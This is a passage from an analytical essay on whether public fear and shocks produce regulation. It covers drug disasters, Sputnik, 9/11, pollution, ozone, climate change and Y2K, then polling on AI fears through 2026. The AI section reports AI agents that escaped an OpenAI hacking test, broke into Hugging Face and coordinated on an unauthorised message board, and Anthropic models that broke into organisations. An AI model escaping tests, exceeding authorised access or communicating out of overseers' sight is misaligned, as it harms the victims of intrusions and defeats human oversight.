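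Rallies usually fade quickly. Gallup calculated that earlier presidents typically lost five points of approval within one to four weeks of their peak, but Bush's approval did not fall below 85% until January 2002. A year after the attacks, Moore reported in *Rally Effect of 9/11 Terrorist Attacks Virtually Gone* that little of the wider surge of confidence in government remained, although Bush's rating was still well above its level before the attacks. By June 2005, his approval had fallen to 45% in Gallup's polling.

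The Patriot Act remained in force after that mood had passed. Congress had set 16 of the act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but made most of them permanent in 2006. Congress did not end the mass collection of Americans' phone records until 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed it. This fits Downs's argument that institutions founded during a brief alarm often survive it. The approval ratings are only indirect evidence, though, because someone could approve of Bush without having heard of the Patriot Act.

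A frightened public does not always rally behind its president. Mueller had counted Sputnik among the events that might produce a rally, yet Eisenhower's approval fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% that November. Sputnik cannot explain the whole fall, because the economy was weakening and Eisenhower had recently sent troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. But his opponents attacked him at once for letting the country fall behind, whereas leading Democrats supported the president in 2001. Another political scientist, Richard Brody, argued that the opposition's response decides whether a rally happens, because people take their cue from what opposition leaders say.

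The case counts against Douthat if he means that governments need a technological leap before they can greatly extend their power over ordinary people, since an attack was enough here. It supports him if he means that people must first feel a danger. The phone records also support his point about tools, because a government could not have searched them on that scale before computers.

### Proposals that were already waiting

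None of these governments started from nothing when the shock came.

| Shock | What existed beforehand | Time from shock to law |
|---|---|---|
| Elixir deaths, autumn 1937 | Copeland's bill, four years old | About 8 months |
| Thalidomide story, July 1962 | Kefauver's bill, a year old | Under 3 months |
| Sputnik, October 1957 | An aeronautics agency and an education plan | 10 to 11 months |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Surveillance powers that officials had sought for years | 45 days |

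After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for some of the powers later included in the Patriot Act, and Congress refused several of them. After the attacks of 2001, Congress approved powers much like those it had refused. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which a crisis helps whoever already has a proposal.

The proposals did not always address the cause of the shock. Kefauver's rule on effectiveness did not, and neither did the education act that followed Sputnik, since American schools had not caused the delay in launching a satellite. The army could have launched one a year earlier, but Eisenhower's government had chosen to keep its satellite programme separate from its military missiles. After a shock, legislators have a strong reason to act but much less guidance about what to do. Supporters of very different AI laws therefore all have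 reason to draft them early.

As with the test ban, the length of the delay depends on the starting date. The 1938 act came eight months after the elixir deaths but five years after the first bill, so most of the legislative work came before the disaster.

### Fear of a product and fear of an enemy

When people feared a medicine, the government restrained drug companies by making them prove that a drug was safe, and later that it worked, before they could sell it. Fear of the Soviet Union or terrorists instead led the government to give itself more money and power and to try to move faster than the enemy.

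After hijackers used airliners as weapons on 11 September, people feared those who might misuse the technology more than the technology itself. Hardly anyone proposed building fewer airliners or making them slower. Officials searched passengers, strengthened cockpit doors and watched for the next group of hijackers, and the airlines received federal aid.

This tendency has exceptions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept private companies out of the nuclear business largely because Congress feared losing secrets to the Soviet Union. Fear of an enemy can lead to restraint if both sides come to see the weapon as the greater danger. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the leaders of the two superpowers fear nuclear war more than each other for a while, which pushed them towards a test ban.

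People could see an advanced AI model as a dangerous product or as a rival's achievement. If a model sold by an American company killed its users, the elixir would be the closer precedent, and legislators might demand testing before release. A major advance announced by a Chinese laboratory would be more like Sputnik, and the pressure would probably be to build faster and worry about safety later. A burst of progress could therefore make safety regulation harder to pass if it came from a rival country.

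Thiel's world state would have to restrain technology, as drug regulators do, but with powers that democracies have usually granted only against an enemy. Neither the drug disasters nor the security shocks produced that combination. An enemy also tends to unite one country against another, which wouldn't help create a world state. An AI system that escaped human control might be an exception, because it would threaten every country and people could fear it both as a faulty product and as an adversary.

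## Can a slow-moving danger win broad support?

Elixir Sulfanilamide killed people within weeks, and the attacks of 11 September did so within hours. Pollution and climate change build up gradually, with no single moment when most people can see them. They are a fair test of Thiel's argument because he cited environmentalism as already "pretty powerful". Douthat replied that it was not powerful enough in its current form.

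### The American wave of 1970

Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described how pesticides such as DDT, which farmers had used freely since the Second World War, were poisoning wildlife and people. It became a best seller. *The Guardian* (1992), the US Environmental Protection Agency's history of its own origins, credits Carson with launching a movement that wanted the government to punish polluters.

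Most Americans took years to make pollution a priority. In 1965 Gallup showed Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should give the most attention. 17% chose air and water pollution. When Gallup repeated the question in late April 1970, 53% did, and only crime ranked higher, according to a review of the polls by Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington.

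Two accidents in 1969 are the usual explanation for the rise of the environmental movement. An oil well off Santa Barbara, California, spilled three million gallons into the sea, and newspapers printed photographs of dead birds. A few months later, oil and debris on the Cuyahoga River caught fire in Cleveland, Ohio. National Geographic (2019) describes the two events as helping to galvanise environmentalists.

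The river fire probably had less influence than people think. The Cuyahoga had burned many times before, and the photograph in *Time* magazine showed a larger fire from 1952. Adler (2002), in *Fables of the Cuyahoga*, calls much of the story mythology, and E&E News reports that the congressional staff who wrote the Clean Water Act of 1972 agree with him that people exaggerate the fire's influence on the law. Cleveland's voters had approved $100 million to clean up the river in November 1968, seven months before the fire. The small 1969 fire became national news largely because people were already worried about pollution.

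Public concern about the environment had been growing for years before either accident. *Give Earth a Chance* (Rome, 2003) reports that the Sierra Club, a conservation group, doubled its membership between 1960 and 1965 and tripled it in the next five years. Magazines published more than four times as many articles on the environment in the late 1960s as in the late 1950s. In the oil industry's own poll, the American Petroleum Institute's *1967 API Public Opinion Survey on Air and Water Pollution*, 75% of respondents wanted carmakers to fit pollution controls even if cars cost more.

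Postwar industrial growth explains the environmental movement better than the accidents do, and it gives Douthat some support. Rome notes that historians cite new hazards such as nuclear fallout, synthetic pesticides and much larger power stations, all of which came from rapid technical progress. They also cite rising incomes, which made people less willing to accept pollution as the price of growth, and the spread of ecological ideas. But Rome argues that these trends explain only why the movement came after the war. He attributes its rise in the 1960s to political causes, including the roles of Democrats who wanted a purpose beyond raising incomes, discontented middle-class women, and student protesters.

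Technical progress therefore contributed slowly, through years of ordinary use. Families in new suburbs found detergent foam coming out of their taps. Scientists were also learning that everyday pollution did lasting harm. Salon (2016) quotes the acting Surgeon General telling Congress in December 1970 of "abundant scientific evidence" linking polluted air to bronchitis, emphysema and lung cancer. This gradual process fits Thiel's view better than Douthat's. But people could see and smell much of the pollution, so the case is an imperfect guide to dangers they have only had described to them.

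### Earth Day and the laws

Organised activity can also change opinion without an accident or an invention. Between 20 and 25 million Americans, about one in ten, took part in the first Earth Day on 22 April 1970. In *Every Day is Earth Day*, Hungerman and Moorthy (2021) used that day's weather to test whether the event had a lasting effect. They assumed that unexpected rain spoiled the events but was unrelated to how much a community already cared about the environment. Ten to twenty years later, people in places where it had rained were less supportive of environmental spending, especially if they had been under 20 in 1970. Rain on other days that April generally made no difference. The effect was small. Among the younger group, one standard deviation more rain raised opposition to spending by 0.08 of a standard deviation.

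Congress passed the first major law, the National Environmental Policy Act, in late 1969, and President Richard Nixon signed it on New Year's Day 1970, before the first Earth Day. It requires federal agencies to report the likely environmental effects of their projects, which puts it on the disclosure rung. Nixon then combined offices from several departments into the EPA, which opened in December 1970.

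The Clean Air Act, which Nixon signed on 31 December, was much more demanding. It required carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years, although they did not yet have the technology. The Congressional Record (1970) gives the Senate vote as 73 to 0, and National Geographic reports a single vote against the bill in the House. Nixon had considered a veto because Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, had added the tough rules for cars. According to Legal Planet's *The Clean Air Act Turns Fifty* (2020), his aides persuaded him to sign and ask for changes later. Carmakers won several delays, but the law still governs American air pollution.

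Public attention to pollution faded, as Downs had predicted. By 1977 few people mentioned it when pollsters asked an open-ended question about the country's biggest problems. But the share who called air pollution "very serious" when asked about it directly rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in 1976, according to Resources for the Future. Surveys described in Environmental Law Reporter's *Despite Recession Environment Wins Out Over Resource Shortages* (1975) found that most people still supported cleaner air and water during a recession, even if energy cost more.

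Politicians who mistook fading attention to the environment for fading support suffered politically. According to The American Prospect (1992), President Ronald Reagan's advisers thought environmentalism was a preoccupation of well-off suburban liberals. By the end of 1983, his interior secretary and EPA head had resigned after public disputes. His successor, George H. W. Bush, strengthened the Clean Air Act in 1990.

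### A hole that nobody had seen

Damage to the ozone layer is a harder case for Douthat, because scientists predicted it before anyone had observed it. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that companies had used in refrigerators since the 1930s and later in spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift into the upper atmosphere intact. Molina and Rowland argued that sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, and that each chlorine atom would destroy a great many ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so thinning it would cause more skin cancer.

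American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half anyway, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), though a recession in the same years may have contributed. In 1975 S. C. Johnson, a large maker of household products, stopped using CFCs, and in 1978 the federal government banned nearly all CFC sprays. All of this happened before the public had seen images of an ozone hole, and when no doctor could identify a patient whom CFCs had harmed.

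The ban also cost little. Manufacturers could switch to butane or a pump, often for less money, and anyone could buy a roll-on deodorant. The CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to replace, and the government left those uses alone. By the mid-1980s, growth in these other uses had offset most of the worldwide fall in CFC production. European governments had the same evidence but also had large CFC producers to protect, and they did much less.

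Diplomats began work on a treaty to protect the ozone layer before they knew of any hole in it. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention, committing themselves to research and cooperation but not to cuts in CFCs, the chemicals that damage ozone. That May, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. NASA turned satellite measurements into colour pictures of the loss, and people began to call it a hole. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Governments later agreed on a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996, and every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

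People who studied the negotiations disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the talks. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates set it aside because scientists had not yet explained it. The political scientist Karen Litfin replied in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole still changed their thinking by showing that the atmosphere could deteriorate suddenly in ways nobody had predicted. The hole's effect on the later phase-out is clearer. In March 1988 an international panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, and within days DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, promised to stop making the gases.

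DuPont had fought regulation in the 1970s but came out in favour of international limits in 1986, a year before the protocol. It already faced restrictions at home and wanted its foreign competitors to face them too. It also expected to sell the replacements, which would cost more than CFCs. This looks like what Wilson called client politics. But the prospect of regulation had itself helped to create the replacements that made regulation easier, since DuPont had slowed its research into them around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely.

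The United States had a strong reason to join the Montreal Protocol even without public pressure. The EPA estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Estimates that far ahead are very uncertain, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimates were far off. Voters also seemed willing to accept the costs they could foresee. *Attitudes Toward the Environment Twenty-Five Years After Earth Day* (Bowman, 1996) describes polls in which most Americans would ban CFCs even if refrigerators became more expensive, though most would not agree to higher utility bills to protect the environment.

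A vivid image was therefore unnecessary for the spray-can ban, but probably helped turn a partial cut into a phase-out. Affordable substitutes and the small number of producers explain better than the image why ozone differed from other global problems. An AI company that had to stop training more capable models would have no replacement to sell, unless customers would pay for safer models that were no more capable.

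The Montreal Protocol is still the best evidence in Thiel's favour. It comes close to worldwide control of a product, it restricts trade with countries that do not join, and it dealt with a technology half a century old. But each government reports its own figures and enforces the rules on its own territory, so the treaty did not need a world authority with the power to inspect everyone.

### What people say about climate change

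Action on climate change has very wide support. Andre, Boneva and colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries for *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action* (2024). According to IZA, a labour economics institute that hosts the survey's website, these countries contain 92% of the world's population and produce 96% of its greenhouse gas emissions. In the survey, 89% of people wanted more political action, 86% thought that people in their country should try to fight global warming, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income every month to help.

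People greatly underestimated one another's willingness to give. Our World in Data reports that when people were asked what share of others in their country would give 1%, the average guess was 43%. Someone who wrongly believes that few others agree has less reason to speak up or join a campaign. Wide support can therefore stay politically weak, much as a crowd in Granovetter's model can stay silent although many of its members are nearly ready to speak.

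People's stated willingness to pay is less reliable than their demand for action. Respondents did not have to pay anything, and the question did not mention a tax, a fuel price or a lost job. In the Eco-Business interview *Why the global backing for climate action is 'underestimated'*, the researchers warned that support in the survey is not the same as support for a particular policy, which also depends on whether people think the policy is fair and effective.

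Older American polls suggest that willingness to pay falls quickly as the price rises. Bowman cites a 1981 survey in which nearly half of respondents would pay $5 to do something about air pollution, 27% would pay $50, and only 6% would pay $500. A typical household then earned about $19,000 a year, so 1% would have been $190. The question concerned a different problem and probably a single payment, but even the share willing to pay $50 was far below 69%.

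Switzerland offers a better test because its citizens vote on laws. In June 2021, 51.6% of voters rejected a climate law that would have raised the maximum levy on heating fuel and taxed airline tickets. Two years later, 59% approved a law that set a target of net zero emissions by 2050 and offered more than 3 billion francs in subsidies, with no new taxes. Between the votes, Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imported gas look risky, so the switch from taxes to subsidies may not explain the whole difference. Still, Swiss voters accepted the more ambitious goal when the costs were harder to see.

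### What people vote on

Voters show even less urgency in elections. Bowman reports that only 6% of Americans who voted in 1994 named the environment as one of the two or three issues that mattered to their choice. Of those who did not name it, 23% said the candidates had not discussed it, so indifference was not the only reason. Early in George W. Bush's presidency, Gallup found that most Americans sympathised with the environmental movement, but only about a quarter were very worried about the state of the environment.

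Climate change ranked low among US voters' priorities before the 2024 presidential election. In a Gallup poll, 21% of voters called it extremely important to their vote, compared with 52% for the economy. Of the 22 issues on the list, only transgender rights ranked lower. These figures understate the influence of voters who care intensely about climate change, because a small group can decide a party primary or a close election.

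Thiel thinks environmentalism is strongest in Europe, where for a few years it was strong enough to get very demanding laws passed. Greta Thunberg's school strikes drew huge crowds in 2019, and Green parties did well in that year's European elections. That December, the European Commission announced the European Green Deal, a programme to bring the European Union's net emissions to zero by 2050. A 2021 law made that target binding, along with a 55% cut from 1990 levels by 2030. Governments also agreed to end sales of new petrol and diesel cars in 2035. The EU could build on its emissions trading system, which since 2005 has required power stations and factories to hold a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit.

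Opposition grew as the costs reached particular groups. Farmers blocked roads with tractors in early 2024, and the European Commission withdrew a plan to halve pesticide use. That June the Greens' group in the European Parliament won 53 seats, down from 74 in 2019. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt most companies from the new environmental reporting rules and to delay carbon pricing for road fuel and home heating until 2028. The Commission proposed replacing the 2035 car rule with a 90% cut in exhaust emissions, which would let some petrol cars stay on sale.

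Yet Europe did not abandon the main programme. In the same month negotiators agreed on a target of cutting emissions 90% by 2040, although countries could meet part of it by paying for reductions abroad. That distant target and the older permit system were still in place in early 2026. The retreat mostly helped people who faced an identifiable cost, such as farmers, drivers and carmakers. This fits Wilson's account of why costly rules are hard to pass, and suggests they are also hard to keep once the affected groups organise.

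American climate law has been less durable. In 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which relied on subsidies and tax credits, but in 2025 Congress cut back many of them. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the legal basis for regulating cars' greenhouse gas emissions under the Clean Air Act. The Clean Air Act, passed in 1970, had outlasted the alarm that produced it, but a new administration could still decide that it did not apply to a newer danger.

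Almost every country joined the 2015 Paris Agreement, but each sets its own target. The treaty requires governments to report their progress and has no penalty for missing a target. Global climate regulation therefore requires little beyond disclosure.

### Do fires change votes?

If people mainly need to feel a danger before they support acting on it, extreme weather should make them more willing to pay for climate policy. The political scientists Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger tested this in *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (2020). They compared how small areas of California voted on costly environmental ballot measures before and after nearby wildfires. This let them study real votes, whereas earlier researchers often had to rely on polls.

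Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people living within 5 kilometres of a recent fire. The effect shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond 15 kilometres. It was concentrated in areas that usually voted Democratic, and support barely changed in Republican areas.

That is a substantial effect for a close referendum, and it supports Weber's view that personal experience makes people take a risk more seriously. But few voters live within 5 kilometres of any one fire. Hazlett and Mildenberger also conclude that experience affects votes mainly where people already believe in climate change. Republicans and Democrats who see the same fire may blame different causes. AI failures could have a similarly limited effect if people disagree about whether a dangerous technology or a careless company caused them.

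### A danger with a date

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, was a gradual risk with a fixed deadline. Programmers had saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Some programmers had warned of this since the 1970s, but managers had little reason to pay for repairs that would not matter for decades. Meanwhile, computers spread into banking, telephone networks and power stations, so the shortcut became more dangerous each year.

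Small failures began before 2000. In 1997, a Michigan grocer called Produce Palace sued the supplier of its cash registers because the registers crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. By then, governments and companies had begun serious checks of their systems. The US Commerce Department estimated in 1999 that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the problem.

The regulatory response to the Y2K bug was light. American regulators made listed companies disclose how ready they were, and federal examiners inspected banks' preparations. A law of October 1998 encouraged companies to share information by limiting how opponents could use it against them in court. Nobody tried to ban computers or stop companies from installing new ones, because engineers knew how to fix the bug.

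When the year 2000 arrived, little went wrong. An American system for processing spy satellite data failed for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending had been unnecessary, since countries that did far less also had few serious failures. But some of those countries depended less on old software or benefited from repairs that suppliers had made for richer customers, so it is hard to say how much of the money was wasted.

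The Y2K deadline gave managers who might otherwise have left the problem to a successor a reason to act. It let everyone plan backwards from the same day and settled whether the danger was near enough to deserve attention. Mass fear was less important. The work continued through 1999 even though polls showed Americans becoming less worried as they heard about the repairs.

But the fixed date only partly explains the response to Y2K. A bank that ignored the problem would have damaged its own business, so it had a private reason to act, whereas a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else. Governments also set dates for climate targets, such as 2030 and 2050, but they can change them, as the EU did with its deadline for carbon pricing. Experts disagree by decades about when AI might become uncontrollable, and there is no date known in advance,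 as there was for Y2K.

### Wide support and intense support

Environmentalism has had wide support for more than fifty years. On Earth Day's thirtieth anniversary, Gallup still found wide agreement with the movement's goals. But intense support, the kind that changes votes or keeps people campaigning, has been either brief or limited to a minority. Thiel and Douthat could each cite the same polls as evidence for his own view.

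Wide support was enough to protect the American environmental laws of 1970 after public excitement faded, because opponents had to attack something most voters liked. It has helped much less in imposing new costs. The most far-reaching rules either passed during a brief peak of attention, as the Clean Air Act did, or demanded little from most households, as the rules on spray cans did.

| Slow-moving danger | Strongest lasting rules | Rung reached |
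|---|---|---|
| American air and water pollution | Emission standards and permits | Licence |
| Damage to the ozone layer | Phase-out of CFCs in every country | Worldwide control of a few products |
| Climate change in Europe | Tradable permits and binding targets | Licence |
| Climate change worldwide | Duty to report progress under the Paris Agreement | Disclosure |
| Year 2000 problem | Readiness reports and bank inspections, until the date passed | Disclosure and audit |

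Slow dangers have therefore reached every rung except a general moratorium, without a new burst of progress just beforehand. That is more than Douthat's remark suggests. But the only one to reach the top rung involved a small group of chemicals that industry could replace. Climate change touches nearly every industry, and although 89% of people want more action, governments have not accepted a common authority over their emissions. Douthat is right that environmentalism is too weak to build a world state, even though it can achieve a good deal else, as Thiel says.

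## Did public fear of AI grow as AI sped up?

AI is a more direct test of Douthat's argument than pollution or climate change, because pollsters surveyed Americans about it throughout the years it sped up. If visible progress makes people afraid, those polls should show fear rising between 2023 and 2026.

### What the public could see

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by estimating how long tasks, usually in software, take a skilled person, and then finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put that length at about three and a half minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%, but in May 2026 it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, the most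 its tasks could reliably measure.

Most people never see such measurements. They saw ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and later saw companies trying to build data centres (huge buildings full of computers that run AI) near their homes.

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills when they escaped the test. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* reports that neither company knew at first. After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its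 own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned because he feared AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown.

In March, a slight majority of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI was developing faster than they had expected (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, 69% told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. By then, AI had come close to the burst of progress Douthat had in mind, though without an equivalent of Los Alamos.

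### Fear of catastrophe stayed near 60%

The longest comparison comes from Ipsos polls for Reuters that asked Americans about AI's risk to humanity. In May 2023, 61% believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Over two-thirds of Americans wary of AI threats* (2023) adds that 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. In August 2025, Ipsos (2025) asked 4,446 adults whether AI's uncontrollable effects could be so harmful that they might "risk the future of humankind", and 58% agreed, 20% disagreed and 20% did not know. In October 2026, about 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and threaten humanity.

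These figures are not perfectly comparable, because the first two describe all adults and the third describes voters. The wording may also have changed, although the code Ipsos gave its 2025 question suggests that it dates from 2023. The difference in population probably matters little. In August 2025, 65% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans agreed, and both groups were more likely than other adults to be registered to vote, so the figure for voters alone was probably about 60%. Any rise since then is small enough to be due to chance.

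Between the first poll and the last, METR's measure of AI's abilities rose more than 200-fold. About four in ten people had disagreed or been unsure in 2023, so many could have changed their minds, but few seem to have done so. This counts against Douthat's premise about fear.

He could reply that the first poll came six months after the release of ChatGPT, which may have raised public fear before the series began. People could also have come to feel more strongly without changing the total. In August 2025, 24% agreed strongly and 34% agreed somewhat, and the total would be the same if many of the second group had since joined the first. A steady total could also result from two opposite changes. Weber's work on experience and risk suggests that using a chatbot for years without harm would reassure people, while news of break-ins and resignations would alarm them.

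Public support for slowing AI down also predates the events of 2026. In July 2023, YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 72% wanted to slow AI's development and 8% wanted to speed it up, while 86% thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, after the break-ins and the companies' own warnings, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing down would be good and 13% that it would be bad.

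The 17-point drop between the two polls is not a reliable measure of how support for a slowdown changed, because different organisations asked different questions and far more people gave no opinion in the second poll. Among those who took a side, about 90% preferred slowing down in 2023 and about 81% in 2026. The difference in wording alone could explain a gap of that size. But the two polls provide no evidence that demand for a slowdown rose.

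### Some kinds of worry grew

Answers to questions about AI in general have changed more. In December 2025, 63% of registered voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. In polls of about 1,000 people, a change that large is unlikely to be chance. Worry rose most among liberals and voters under 30, by 13 points in each group. The question did not specify what people were worried about, and the whole increase came before the break-ins of 2026. In a Fox News (2026) poll from January, 63% doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly, about the same share as in 2023.

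The events of summer 2026 seem to have had only a small immediate effect on public opinion of AI. In September, Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. That was the highest share since it began asking in March, but the September poll included only 1,277 people, so a 3-point change could easily be chance. Only 11% thought the impact was positive, and about half were unsure or did not answer.

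Worry about AI was widespread by then. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports on an autumn survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September survey in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use them to harm others. Yet very few wanted to stop AI completely, because most thought the country had to compete with China. Without earlier answers to the same questions, these results cannot show whether such fears had grown.

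Concern may even have fallen in some polls. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reviewed surveys published up to late 2025 and concluded that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60%. They also cited research suggesting that concern about AI's harms had fallen. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risk, so they would have had good reason to publicise a rise in fear of extinction, but they found no strong evidence of one.

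| Pollster and question | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI could threaten humanity | 61% (May 2023), 58% (August 2025) | 62% of voters (October 2026) | Little or none |
| Fox News: extremely or very worried about AI | 56% (December 2023) | 63% (December 2025) | Up 7 points |
| Fox News: little faith in federal regulation | Similar (2023) | 63% (January 2026) | Little or none |
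| Reuters/Ipsos: negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Up 3 points, perhaps by chance |

### How 56% and 1% can both be right

A fear can become more prominent in people's minds without becoming more common. AI was still a minor public concern in June 2025, when the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

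In the midterm elections of November 2026, how much AI appeared to matter to voters depended on how pollsters asked. In an exit poll reported by CNN, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote. But when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last on the list, at 1%. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that figure at an event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

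The exit poll let voters rate AI without ranking it against other issues, so a voter could call five issues crucial. Cygnal's figure appears to come from a question that made people choose among issues. If every voter considered AI their third most important issue, all of them could call it a major factor, but none would pick it as the one that decided their vote. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it included people who cared only about a data centre near their home.

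Polls that let voters choose only one issue also hide overlapping concerns. In August 2026, 47% of registered voters named the cost of living as the most important factor in their vote, according to Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026). Some of them may have blamed data centres for high electricity prices, but a question that allows one answer would record only their concern about the cost of living.

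Polls about electricity bills show a similar gap. In June 2026, 77% of Americans worried that data centres would raise electricity costs, according to Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*. In September, Ipsos asked people concerned about data centres for their main worries, and only 35% mentioned higher household bills. Strain on water supplies and the electrical grid came first.

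The rating question better indicates how many people a candidate might please or annoy by taking a position on AI. The single-choice question is closer to measuring how many would change their vote over AI alone, which in 2026 was almost nobody. The exit poll's 23% is close to the 21% who called climate change extremely important to their vote in 2024. The two questions differed, but AI seems to have become, roughly, an issue that many voters care about but few put first.

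Voters may also have found it hard to express their fears by voting. In an October poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, 26% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither party, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. A voter who fears AI but sees no difference between the candidates on AI will choose on other grounds.

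### Forty of 41 local votes

Ballot measures avoid this problem because voters decide one issue at a time. On election day, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, and the side opposed to development won 40. According to Mills, voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have allowed or helped construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that would have covered data centres and other developments.

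These votes are stronger evidence than a poll, because a town that turns away a data centre may give up tax revenue and construction work. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same event as Buchanan, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in the votes. But the 41 places were not typical of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where a company wants to build or where opponents have already organised. The results are therefore weak evidence about towns that nobody has approached.

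Opposition to data centres was widespread elsewhere too. Reuters (2026) reported that in June only 33% of Americans thought building data centres rapidly was mainly a good thing. In the October ABC poll, 72% of respondents and 58% of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their own community. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed Americans about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. Its *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* found that opposition had grown between the two surveys.

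News of escaped agents cannot have caused that growth. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives 19 July as the last day of the second survey, the day before OpenAI established that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

People who used AI were almost as likely to oppose a local data centre as people who did not. Annenberg found that 60% of both light and heavy users opposed one, compared with 64% of non-users. Heavy users were the most optimistic about what AI would do for the country, as Weber's findings would suggest. But people who already like AI are also more likely to use it, which could also explain this optimism.

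It is hard to tell how much of this opposition was about AI. People complained about water, electricity and the environment, as they might about any large industrial building. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Persily thought wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any particular thing AI had done.

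Mamo's account supports Douthat's argument more than the polls on extinction do, because it connects the speed of change to political anger. But it is one adviser's impression, and the voters he describes feared losing control over their own lives, not AI killing everyone.

### Jobs, bills or extinction

The October ABC poll asked people about several possible consequences of AI's growth. Far fewer saw a "high risk" of extinction than of the others.

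| Possible consequence | Share who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality increases | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The 33% is consistent with the 62% who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten humanity, because the first question was about a high risk and the second was about a possibility. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who believed him would agree that it could happen but might not call the risk high. A third of the country is still a remarkable share for such an outcome, but there are no earlier answers to the same question to show whether it was new.

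The summer's events may partly explain the top answer, since hacking was what OpenAI's agents had done. But people had been hearing about ordinary hackers for decades, and this question also has no earlier figure to compare it with.

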